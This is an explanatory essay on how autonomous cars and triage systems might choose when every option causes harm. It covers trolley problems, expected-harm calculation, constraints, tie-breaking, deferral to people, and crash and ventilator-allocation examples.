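# How autonomous systems can choose when every option causes harm: expected benefit within constraints, tie-breaking and handing over to people

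## What an unavoidable-harm dilemma is and what the bounded rule proposes

An unavoidable-harm dilemma is a choice in which every available option harms someone or allows someone to be harmed. A driverless car may round a bend and find people in its lane, with a wall on one side and a pedestrian on the other. A hospital may have one free ventilator and two patients who will probably die without it. Human drivers make such choices by reflex and doctors have more time to think, but someone must decide what an automated system will do months or years before anyone is in danger.

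The most familiar answer is to add up the harm and choose the option with the least. It comes from utilitarianism, which *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* (Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson, 2020) describes as the theory that the right action is the one expected to produce the greatest good. An option's expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over everyone affected. Expected benefit is calculated the same way. An option that puts four people at a 25% risk of death each has an expected harm of one death, the same as an option that kills one person for certain. The sum relies on aggregation, which means adding up the harms or claims of different people so that many can outweigh one.

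Most moral theories give expected good some weight. Utilitarians hold that nothing else counts, while their critics add fairness, people's freedom to choose for themselves, or a stronger duty to avoid harming than to help. The bounded rule, which the following sections examine, takes a middle position. The system chooses the option with the greatest expected benefit, but only among options that no constraint forbids and only where the estimates are good enough to support a choice. A constraint rules out an option however much benefit it would bring. For instance, Germany's ethics rules for automated driving forbid choosing victims by personal features such as age. Two options are tied when the main criteria do not separate them or the estimates are not accurate enough to do so. Deferral means that the system passes the decision to a person.

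### From the tram to the ventilator

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), introduced the trolley problem by comparing two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. In the second, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

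Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure, from positive duties, which are duties to bring aid. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone in order to bring aid, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter, so the driver's case does not show that the judge may do so. Foot applied the same distinction to medicine. Doctors may withhold a scarce drug from a patient who needs the whole supply if five others could each live on a fifth of it, because they are weighing aid against aid, but they may not kill a man to make a serum from his body.

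The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this too simple. In *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), she replaced the driver with a bystander standing by a switch. If the bystander does nothing, she kills nobody but lets five people die. On Foot's account she should therefore leave the switch alone, but Thomson judged that she may throw it. A surgeon, however, may not cut up a healthy young man to give his organs to five patients. Thomson gave the name "trolley problem" to the question of why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not.

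One answer is that the surgeon needs the young man's body, whereas the bystander could save the five even if the man on the side track vanished. Thomson challenged this answer with a case in which the side track loops back to the main one, so that only the man's body stops the trolley from reaching the five. The bystander now does need his body, but Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley. Much later she gave up her objection to Foot's solution. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article on her last views, reports and disputes this change of mind.

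Philosophers have no agreed principle that explains all of these verdicts. But far more people share the verdicts on the tram driver and the surgeon than accept any one explanation of them, so a designer can forbid what the surgeon would do without first settling why it is wrong. Foot's sorting of the cases also helps. A car that will hit someone on every path is in the tram driver's position, and a hospital short of ventilators is in the position of the doctors with the scarce drug. Neither has to injure one person to aid others, which is where she thought counting lives no longer settles the choice.

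Engineers took up the question much later. Hölzer, of the Hamburg University of Technology, cites a literature review that dates the first publication on how self-driving cars should decide in such cases to 2014. Goodall (2014) argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that even a car with perfect sensors and negligible reaction time will sometimes crash. For example, a distracted truck driver may approach from behind while the car is boxed in by others at a traffic light. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, in which every path open to the machine ends in a collision.

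Goodall's main example has a bus veering into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants, or meet the bus head-on in a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past. That avoids a crash if the bus swings back, which is unlikely, and otherwise causes a crash worse than the head-on one. To compare the three paths he offered what he called a primitive formula:

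$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of outcomes that one path could lead to, $s(x)$ is the severity of outcome $x$, and $P(x \mid X)$ is its probability if the car takes that path. The formula gives the path's expected harm. Goodall thought the probabilities were the hardest part technically and the severities were the hardest part morally, because the severities put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

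Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, used the term "crash-optimization" for choosing the course likely to do the least harm once a crash is certain. He argued that a principle that looks reasonable can produce an answer many people would dispute. In his example, a car with one occupant meets a school bus on a cliff road. If each of the 30 people at risk in a collision has a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected toll is ten deaths. Driving off the cliff would kill only the car's occupant, so minimising expected deaths means choosing the cliff.

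Writers disagree about how much the tram stories can teach engineers. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, lists several ways real crashes differ from the stories. Their outcomes are uncertain. Programmers fix the response in advance, for every car that runs the software. The people at risk may have helped to cause the danger, whereas everyone on Foot's tracks is innocent. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that uncertainty adds a problem but doesn't remove the need to decide what to value. A designer who multiplies values by probabilities must still have chosen the values, and simplified cases help with that choice whether or not cars ever face them. Keeling seems right about this, and his reply also suggests deciding what to value separately from estimating probabilities, so that doubts about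 what counts as harm do not get mixed up with doubts about the size of a risk.

The same calculation arises in medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first, or at all, when there is not enough care for everyone. In 2020, during the pandemic, Savulescu and colleagues imagined two patients who need the same ventilator. Alessandro is a 68-year-old doctor with lung disease, and Jason is a 52-year-old businessman who is otherwise well. If Jason has a 90% chance of recovery and Alessandro 10%, a hospital that treats patients like Jason saves nine of every ten it treats, compared with one of every ten if it treats patients like Alessandro. On the utilitarian view, a survivor's life expectancy also matters, as does time on the ventilator, because one patient who needs it for four weeks may take the place of four who need it for a week each.

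Other doctors and ethicists wanted more than one measure. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020), published the same spring in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Emanuel and colleagues named four values: maximising benefits, treating people equally, rewarding those who are useful to others in the emergency, and giving priority to the worst off. They held that no single value is enough to decide who gets a scarce treatment.

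### A second on the road, an hour on the ward

The two settings differ most in time. Typical accidents leave one to two seconds to react, according to Lin, while some simulator experiments suggest that a driver who has been reading or napping needs up to 40 seconds to understand the situation again. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a car travelling at 30 to 72 km/h towards a junction blocked by a truck. No strategy avoided more than 27% of the collisions when impact was 0.7 seconds away or less, but evasive steering avoided all of them when it was more than 1.3 seconds away. The simulation covered one junction on a dry road with room to steer, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to other places. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested driving models by inserting objects into their path. Collisions that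 hard braking could not prevent occurred only when the look-ahead was half a second, and they made up 22% to 28% of the samples at that setting.

Nobody can consult a passenger in that time, so people can influence the car's choice only beforehand, when they write the rule.

A hospital usually has minutes or hours to decide, and a clinician is nearby. According to Beck and Braunwald, Emanuel and colleagues proposed that hospitals appoint triage officers, physicians not involved in the patients' direct care, to apply the guidelines and relieve bedside clinicians of that burden. Savulescu and colleagues, following the philosopher Richard Hare, distinguish rough rules for quick decisions from careful reflection when there is time. Triage allows for both, but a car has time only for the rules, so deferral, however it is designed, can do much less in a car than in a hospital. A car therefore depends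 more on its default action, which is what the system does when it can neither decide nor reach a person in time.

### The rule as a procedure

The rule is "bounded" because it applies only to unavoidable-harm dilemmas and, within them, lets expected benefit determine only part of the decision. The word has a different meaning in "bounded rationality", where it refers to limits on the decision-maker's time, information and computing power. The procedure has six steps.

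1. Check that the harm is unavoidable. If some option harms nobody and leaves nobody to be harmed, take it and stop.
2. Remove the options that a constraint forbids. This comes before any counting, so that a large enough benefit cannot buy a forbidden option back.
3. Estimate the expected harm or benefit of each option that is left, and how far each estimate may be off.
4. Test whether the difference between the options is reliable. If the best one leads by more than error in the estimates could plausibly explain, choose it.
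5. If it does not, treat the options as tied, and either apply a tie-breaker stated in advance or defer to a person. The tie-breaker might be the number of people saved, a lottery or a secondary consideration, which is a factor such as age or occupation that may count only in a tie.
6. Record the options, the estimates and the reason for the choice, and have people review the record afterwards.

This order resembles what philosophers call lexical priority, in which a lower-ranked consideration counts only when all higher-ranked ones are equal. Under strict lexical priority, the tie-breakers would almost never apply, because two estimates are hardly ever exactly equal. The bounded rule therefore also counts options as equal when nobody can reliably tell them apart. How broadly to define "equal" is a judgement that somebody has to defend, and it matters a lot because it affects how often the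 tie-breakers apply.

### Two cases with invented numbers

Two cases will run through all the steps. Their numbers are invented and fixed, and describe no real car, road or patient.

In the car case, where only deaths count as harm, a driverless car can no longer stop in time and has three options. It can stay in its lane and hit two pedestrians who have stepped out, swerve into a barrier and endanger its one passenger, or mount the pavement, where one bystander is standing.

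| Option | Who is at risk | Risk of death each | Expected deaths | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | two pedestrians | 8% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Barrier | one passenger | 12% | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Pavement | one bystander | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. A rule that only minimises expected harm does not use the standard error column and selects the pavement, at 0.10 expected deaths. The lane ranks last only because the risks to its two pedestrians are added together; each of them faces a lower risk than the passenger or the bystander would.

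Many people will have another reason to object to steering onto the pavement. Kauppinen describes a similar case in which three men racing each other home jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can miss them only by steering onto the pavement, towards a man walking there. Kauppinen holds that this would be wrong, even though it puts one life at risk instead of three, because the runners created the danger and the walker did not. In the car case the two pedestrians stepped out, but whether they were careless is left open.

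In the bed case, a hospital has one intensive-care bed and three patients who need it. The gain is how many extra years of life doctors expect the bed to give each patient, and the standard deviation measures how uncertain that estimate is. The last column gives each patient's short-term risk of dying without the bed.

| Patient | Expected gain (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Short-term risk of death without the bed |
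|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0.45 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.60 |

A rule that only maximises expected benefit gives the bed to A, who would gain eight years but has a 90% chance of surviving the short term without it. A sickest-first rule gives it to C, who is in the most danger but would gain half as much as A. Neither rule picks B, who comes second on both measures.

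## Checking that the harm cannot be avoided

Before a hospital compares A, B and C, someone has to check that only one bed is available. The next town may have a free one, or a patient may leave intensive care tonight. Similarly, a car should not weigh two pedestrians against a bystander if hard braking would spare all three. The check comes first because the later steps suit only tragic choices. If a car used them in an ordinary emergency, it could swerve onto the pavement, towards someone who was in no danger, to avoid a collision that braking would have prevented.

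False alarms matter more when real dilemmas are rarer. Suppose a car encounters a real dilemma once every 100 million miles and its software wrongly reports one every 10 million miles (both rates are invented). Over 100 million miles, the rule for dilemmas would run eleven times, ten of them by mistake, even though one person would drive for several centuries, on average, before getting a false alarm.

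### The test for a vehicle

A car passes the test for a dilemma only if every path it can still reach ends in a collision that could seriously hurt someone. The grip of the tyres limits which paths it can reach. Braking to a stop and steering clear of an obstacle need roughly these distances:

$$d_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{steer}} = v\sqrt{\frac{2w}{a}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ is the strongest acceleration the tyres can produce in any direction, and $w$ is how far sideways the car has to move. This example uses 7 m/s² for $a$, which is plausible on a dry road, and 2 metres for $w$. At 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, the car needs 14 metres to stop and 10.6 metres to steer clear. At twice that speed, it needs 56 metres to stop but only 21 to steer clear. Real distances are longer because the formulas leave out reaction time and the time the car takes to straighten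 up again. But braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while steering distance grows only in proportion to speed, so software that considers braking alone will report many false dilemmas on fast roads. Goodall also noted that braking and swerving together is often better at highway speeds.

Steering avoids the harm only if the new path is clear. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes the rule in United Nations regulation R157 for cars that drive themselves in a lane while a person stays ready to take over. The car may swerve if that is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for everyone else. The swerve must not cause a collision with another road user or force a car in the next lane to brake harder than its driver can manage.

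This check is difficult because the car can only estimate where people are from imperfect sensors and predict roughly where they will go. Goodall describes how roboticists check a machine's planned paths so that it never enters an inevitable collision state. When the people and vehicles nearby are unpredictable, this requires a probability model of how they will behave. A path must therefore count as clear when the chance of a serious collision is below some small threshold. Goodall pointed out that a car literally ordered never to let a human come to harm might not leave the driveway, so the threshold cannot be zero.

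If the car cannot tell whether it has a way out, it should assume that it has one. If that assumption is wrong, the car will still brake hard and look for a gap, but the opposite mistake may make it steer at somebody. Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz, similarly recommends braking by default because swerving adds risks that the system cannot control. In a real dilemma, however, assuming there is a way out can lead to more expected harm. In the car case, braking in the lane gives 0.16 expected deaths, compared with 0.10 for steering onto the pavement.

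### Whether a good car ever needs the rule

Many engineers think autonomous systems should never have to choose between harms. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, a 2026 article from the French motoring site Caradisiac, quotes David Twohig, a former director at the robotaxi company Waymo. He said that journalists and philosophers discuss trolley problems but engineers do not, because a driverless car must never get into one, and its designers build it so that it never reacts too late. According to Caradisiac, Volvo Autonomous Solutions rejects the problem on the same grounds.

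Many emergencies begin when a driver goes too fast for the road he can see, follows too closely or looks away. A car that always keeps enough clear road ahead to stop doesn't have to choose whom to hit. Code that can steer a car at a person is itself a hazard, and engineers could put the effort of writing it into earlier detection, which would help in every emergency.

Responsibility-sensitive safety is the best-known attempt to turn this idea into exact rules. Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. It sets minimum distances ahead and to the side, tells the car to slow down where parked vehicles or corners may hide someone, and does not let it insist on its right of way against a driver who ignores it. The distance to the car in front is:

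$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_r\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_r\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and takes time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at $a_r$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$. The front car travels at $v_f$ and brakes no harder than $b_f$. If both cars do 14 m/s, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 5 and 8 m/s², the gap must be 17.5 metres. (If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero.)

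The guarantee depends on those assumed rates. If the car in front hits a stopped lorry and halts on the spot, the last term disappears and the rear car needs nearly 30 metres. A designer could require 30 metres everywhere, but traffic would slow and other drivers would keep moving into the gap, so whoever sets the rates has to decide how much of this risk to leave.

The scheme aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though it may still be in one that someone else causes. It also requires the car to avoid such a crash if it can do so without causing another, for example by swerving into an empty lane. It leaves open what the car should do in a dilemma, where every way of avoiding the crash would cause another.

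Goodall's car, boxed in at a traffic light while a distracted truck driver approaches, has made no mistake and still cannot escape. Twohig said that the car "must never" find itself in such a position. That is a design goal, and it seems right. It's also a good reason to put far more effort into avoiding dilemmas than into resolving them. The headline turns the goal into a prediction, which fails wherever other people share the road, as Goodall's example shows.

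Designers who leave the dilemma out of the software still decide its outcome. If they program a car to always brake in its lane, it will hit the two pedestrians in the car case. That may be a good policy, but they need to justify it like any other.

A more general argument is that the way a car drives affects how risk is divided among road users, even when nothing goes wrong. A car that overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches can keep nearer to one or the other. Suppose that on each pass the cyclist has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying and the passenger a 1 in 20 million chance. Over a billion passes, 100 cyclists and 50 passengers would die. If the cars kept half a metre further from the cyclist, the totals might be 60 cyclists and 80 passengers. The lane position therefore affects who dies, even though no single pass is a dilemma. Similarly, driving faster saves passengers time but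 puts pedestrians at greater risk. Hölzer warns that a system that reduces the total number of crashes may still move risk from its occupants to people outside.

This argument is harder for the industry to answer than the tram stories because it doesn't depend on a rare event. But it doesn't show that the bounded rule should run on every drive. A car has time to plan an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre, and some planning algorithms explicitly distribute such risks. The bounded rule applies once the risk on every remaining path exceeds the threshold. A designer therefore needs a policy for each situation, and the one for ordinary driving will probably affect many more people.

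### What robotaxi records can show

Crash records support part of the engineers' case. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Of the eleven crash types it compares, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. In September 2026 Waymo published figures for more than 270 million miles, up to the end of June. It counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. There were also 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, so the cars have not protected their passengers by putting people outside at greater risk than human drivers would.

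These are the company's own figures, though others can check them against public crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage.

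The crashes that remain are better evidence about dilemmas than the totals are. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but they had 88 in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with an expected 169. These rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the cars' injury crashes. According to Smart Cities Dive, the institute found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. So the cars cause far fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers do, but are still exposed to other people's mistakes, like Goodall's car at the light. Waymo also simulated its software in fatal crashes that had happened to human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when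 it replaced the other driver. In the remaining 18%, good driving was not enough to avoid the crash, although Waymo's summary doesn't establish whether the software had a choice between victims in any of them.

These records do not count dilemmas. A crash report describes what the car hit and how badly people were hurt, but not the paths the car rejected. Many dilemmas would also leave no death to report. In the car case, if the two pedestrians' risks are independent, both survive about 85% of the time even if the car stays in its lane.

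The mileage is also still short for very rare events. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Goodall reported in 2014 that a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Dilemmas are probably rarer still. If reviewers checked all 271.3 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found no dilemmas, the usual 95% upper limit would be three, or one per 90 million miles. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so even that result would be compatible with some 35,000 dilemmas a year if every car drove itself, though the true number could be close to zero. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where higher speeds make stopping harder, and its cities have hardly any snow.

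### The test for a hospital

For triage, the test is whether the hospital could serve everyone by moving a patient, finding more capacity or letting someone wait safely. In *Beyond Individual Triage*, Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) explain that hospitals normally treat people in the order they arrive, and a full hospital sends later patients elsewhere. Triage starts when the other hospitals are also full or the journey is too dangerous.

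How soon that happens depends partly on decisions made away from the bedside. Pugh and colleagues imagined a country dividing 1,000 new ventilators among four regions, either by population or by excess demand per head, which is how far each region's peak need exceeds its capacity, relative to its population. They considered the second method the most plausible egalitarian one. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures.

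| Region | Capacity before | Peak demand | Share of peak met, split by population | Share of peak met, split by excess demand per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1,000 | 2,000 | 64% | 58% |
| Large deprived urban area | 700 | 2,500 | 41% | 38% |
| Rural area | 300 | 2,200 | 21% | 36% |
| Affluent younger city | 500 | 1,000 | 72% | 60% |

If the country divides the ventilators by population, a patient in the younger city is more than three times as likely to find a free one at the peak as a patient in the rural area. The other method reduces this to less than twice as likely. Under both methods, doctors in all four regions have to triage patients, and a bedside rule cannot correct the difference between regions.

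The timing of the regional peaks matters even more. The country has 3,500 places after the delivery, and no region ever needs more than 2,500. If the regions peaked one after another, and ventilators, staff or patients could move between them, there might be no triage anywhere. In practice, the peaks overlap and some patients are too ill to travel. Even so, a hospital can't show that it has a shortage until it knows what its neighbours have free.

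The bed case passes the test only if no other hospital can take any of the three patients and no second bed will open in time. Partial solutions also count. If another hospital can take one patient, only two still compete for the bed. A is the most likely to manage a wait, with a short-term risk of 0.10, but that is still too high to call the wait safe. The later sections assume that the hospital has tried all of these options and still has one bed for three patients.

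### Signs of a false dilemma

A short list of options should make a reviewer suspicious. Designers tend to list dramatic options, such as swerving into the barrier or onto the pavement, and forget about braking while steering slightly. In the car case, the 8% risk of staying in the lane has to be the risk under full braking. If it is the risk at constant speed, the best option may be missing from the table. Hospital lists can have the same gap when they include the patients and the bed but leave out the ambulance.

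Overconfident perception is harder to spot, because the software reports high confidence even when it is wrong. Goodall describes a study from the early 2000s in which researchers at Virginia Tech fitted ordinary cars with sensors and looked for near-crashes. Some safe manoeuvres looked like near-crashes in the data, such as when a driver approached a stopped queue at speed and then moved sharply into an empty turning lane. To distinguish them, the researchers had to watch video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. Hölzer adds that current systems cannot always determine how many people are present, and that children are harder to detect because they are smaller. Such errors can change which option ranks best. If one of the two pedestrians in the car case is a false detection, the lane's expected deaths fall from 0.16 to 0.08, and the lane goes from the worst option to the best.

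Sometimes an earlier choice creates a real dilemma. With the same tyres as before, a car doing 14 m/s that first sees the pedestrians 10 metres ahead will still be doing about 7.5 m/s when it reaches them, however hard it brakes. At 11.8 m/s it would have stopped just in time. The faster car still needs the rule to choose a path, but the lesson for its designers is that it should have taken the bend more slowly. Hospitals can create similar dilemmas through their admissions. Pugh and colleagues imagine one region that gives intensive care to everyone who might benefit and another that expects a surge and admits only the patients with the best chances. The first runs out of ventilators much sooner, while the second turns patients away before it is full. A reviewer who looks only at the day the last bed was filled would miss both regions' admissions decisions.

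## Setting the constraints that benefit may not override

In the car case, steering onto the pavement has the lowest expected harm, at 0.10 deaths, so a system that only adds up harm would choose it. The bounded rule lets a designer exclude that option before comparing totals. Philosophers have offered several reasons for doing so, but these reasons forbid different things. A designer who adopts a constraint without its reason may find that it forbids nothing in the case at hand.

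### Four objections to adding up harm

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a whole society as if it were one person. Someone who has a tooth pulled bears the pain but also gets the benefit of avoiding more pain later. But when a society harms one member to help others, their gains do not make up for that member's loss. Robert Nozick concluded in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are "side constraints", which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. In his view, nobody may violate one person's rights even to prevent five similar violations by others.

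Utilitarians reply that they take each person seriously by adding up everyone's losses, because a calculation that ignored the second pedestrian in the lane would give her no weight. This reply is good when everyone stands to lose the same thing, but weaker when many small losses together outweigh a single large one. Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or start a rock slide that will destroy a thousand parked cars. He thinks the driver should let the rocks fall, because the owners' claims are too weak to count at all against the cyclist's. A designer can turn this into a constraint that no amount of property damage or minor injury may outweigh a death or a serious injury.

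Risk makes even that constraint hard to state. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, point out that people take millions of mild painkillers every day, and that the extra traffic from delivering them is bound to kill someone. Hardly anyone would stop the deliveries. The constraint therefore has to allow very small risks of death for small benefits, and must specify the level of risk above which it applies. The risks in the car case, between 8% and 12%, would exceed any sensible level.

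Another objection is to Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to aid them. In 1975 the American philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each set out to drown a child for an inheritance. One drowns the child in the bath, while the other watches as the child slips, hits his head and drowns. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first. Defenders of the distinction answer that both men are so wicked that the difference between their acts is hard to see, and that the difference is clear again in the case of Thomson's surgeon.

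This distinction does little to help a car choose, because the car, like Foot's tram driver, cannot merely stand by. It matters more in a hospital. Giving the only bed to B leaves A and C without it, whereas taking A off a ventilator to free it for B is much closer to injuring A.

A third objection, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Engineers can test a plan by removing the person from the simulation and running it again. If the plan still works, it did not depend on that person. The surgeon's plan fails this test. Steering onto the pavement passes, because the two pedestrians would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. Thomson's looped track is the standard challenge, because she thought the bystander may use the man's body there. A designer can still adopt the constraint, since a car will hardly ever need to hit one person to save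 another. However, the constraint does not protect the bystander on the pavement.

### When one party created the danger

The fourth objection does protect him in most versions of the case. Kauppinen argues that people can lose part of their right not to be harmed by creating a situation in which someone has to bear a risk. This happens only if they could have known that the action created a real risk, could have done something else without giving up too much, and acted voluntarily. If a driver can direct the danger either at such a person or at someone who has done nothing of the kind, the driver should normally direct it at the first. Kauppinen's reason is that the first person took a gamble and the walker did not; he does not claim that careless people deserve to be hit.

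His three friends racing home meet all three conditions. He then changes the story to show that causing the danger is not enough to reduce someone's rights. Three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off a closed course, jump over a barrier and land in front of a car. They had every reason to believe there was no traffic, so they keep their full rights, and the driver may steer towards one man on the footpath to spare the three.

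A car's cameras would record much the same thing in both stories. Kauppinen accepts this and doubts that present or near-future vehicles could judge recklessness in real time. A designer who programmed them to try would risk punishing lost runners, confused patients and small children for their mistakes. A more practical rule would use liability only where the car can detect a good proxy for it, such as whether someone is on the pavement or the carriageway. The proxy is sometimes wrong, as in another of his cases, where two people push a third into the road after an insult and he thinks the driver should steer towards the pushers.

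Deciding how to treat passengers takes less guesswork. According to Kauppinen, someone who chooses to travel by car knows that it may endanger others, and is therefore slightly liable even if a well-maintained car breaks down through bad luck. He concludes that a programmer with no special duty to either side should direct more of the risk at the passenger than at a sunbather in a park. He suggests a weighted lottery, perhaps with a four-fifths chance of endangering the passenger and a one-fifth chance of endangering the sunbather. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that this passenger did nothing that other passengers don't do and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability.

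That answer is plausible for an adult on a trip to lunch, but much less so for a child in the back seat or someone on the way to hospital. He excuses a driver who is taking a heart-attack victim there, because it would have been unreasonable not to drive. A car rarely knows why its passengers are travelling, so a general rule of sacrificing them would also require a judgement that the car cannot make.

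### Exceptions for catastrophe

Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. Most people who accept such constraints would still break them to save a city. Threshold deontology is the view that a constraint holds against ordinary benefits but gives way when breaking it would prevent a great enough catastrophe. Nozick mentioned the question of whether constraints are absolute but largely left it open.

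It is hard to decide where to put the threshold. If it is 1,000 lives, an official may not kill one innocent person to save 999, but may do so if one more person is in danger. That one extra life makes the killing permissible, even though nobody may kill an innocent person to save just one other. Larry Alexander, an American legal philosopher, raised objections like this in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). Defenders reply that many sound distinctions have blurred edges. No single day makes a child an adult, but a fixed legal age of adulthood still works well enough.

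Software needs an exact threshold, and its developers must also specify whether it applies to each event or to the total. Suppose following a constraint adds 0.02 expected deaths each time it applies, and a fleet meets 100,000 dilemmas over its lifetime. No single dilemma comes near a threshold of 1,000 lives, but the policy adds 2,000 expected deaths in total. If the threshold applied to the total, constraints would bind individual drivers but not anyone who writes rules for large numbers of people. Constraints exist to protect each person from being sacrificed for the combined gains of others, so it makes more sense to apply the threshold to one event at a time.

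By that count, a car will almost never reach the threshold. Even Lin's school bus on the cliff road has an expected toll of ten. An exception for catastrophes would also be more prone to false alarms than the test for dilemmas, because real catastrophes are rarer. A car company therefore has good reason to leave the exception out of its software, even if its engineers believe morality allows one.

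### A rule chosen before anyone knows the victims

Defenders of free calculation have a reply to all four objections. Nobody knows today where they will be when a car can no longer avoid causing harm. If the car always takes the path with the fewest expected deaths, everyone's risk falls, including that of the person it eventually hits. Everyone therefore has a reason to agree to the rule in advance.

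Francis and Karhu give the most careful version of the argument. Three unconscious patients have a disease that will soon take one of three equally likely forms. Each form spares one patient, depending on blood type, and kills the other two. Doctors can give a drug to all three patients or to none, and it kills the patient who would have lived and cures the others. Once doctors know the form, giving the drug means knowingly killing one healthy patient to save two, and most people would refuse. Before they know it, the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three. So it seems permissible to program a medical robot, before the form is known, to give the drug later, even though it would be wrong for a doctor to give it then.

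To support this, they split the drug into three, each affecting only one patient. One patient, Ali, would face half the risk if he took his drug. It would be absurd to refuse it because he might then die from the treatment rather than the disease. The same is true for the other two patients, and giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the original one.

The philosopher Johann Frick holds that a procedure is permissible only if people could justify every stage of it, at the time, to everyone affected. He counts a machine's action as a stage, so this robot fails his test. Francis and Karhu answer that machines are not moral agents, so only the human decisions, such as programming and deploying the robot, need a justification. They admit that if it is right to program the robot but wrong to give the drug once the victim is known, it may later be right to override the robot. One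 of their solutions to this puzzle is to limit the argument to systems that nobody can override. That would include a car that has only a second to act, but usually not a hospital tool with a doctor beside it.

A rule can lower everyone's risk and still be unacceptable. A well-known example is a lottery that kills randomly chosen healthy people for their organs. It could raise everyone's life expectancy, but most people find it abhorrent. Another is an ambulance whose software prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when it is carrying enough dying patients. Francis and Karhu discuss both and claim only that an equal chance of being victim or beneficiary gives a rule some justification, which is the most the argument supports.

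It can't show even that much when the chances are unequal. In an invented example, a town has 900,000 people who travel by car and 100,000 who only cycle. Each year its driverless cars face 60 dilemmas in which the car must hit either two people ahead in the lane or one person at the side, and anyone it hits dies. One rule keeps the car in its lane, while the other steers it into the one person at the side.

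| Who is in the lane | Rule | Motorists killed | Cyclists killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two motorists, with a cyclist at the side | Stay in lane | 120 | 0 |
| Always two motorists, with a cyclist at the side | Hit the fewest | 0 | 60 |
| Two motorists in half the cases, two cyclists in the other half | Stay in lane | 60 | 60 |
| Two motorists in half the cases, two cyclists in the other half | Hit the fewest | 30 | 30 |

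In the mixed pattern, hitting the fewest people halves the risk for both groups, so the argument works. When the cyclist is always the one at the side, the rule still halves the number of deaths, and the average resident's yearly risk falls from 1.2 to 0.6 in 10,000. But a cyclist's risk rises from zero to 6 in 10,000, so the rule can't be justified to cyclists by saying that it makes them safer. If a lone cyclist is at the side in $n$ of the 60 dilemmas and two cyclists are in the lane in the rest, $n$ cyclists die under the rule, while $2(60-n)$ would die if the vehicle always stayed in the lane. Cyclists therefore gain from the rule only if they are the pair in the lane in more than 20 of the dilemmas.

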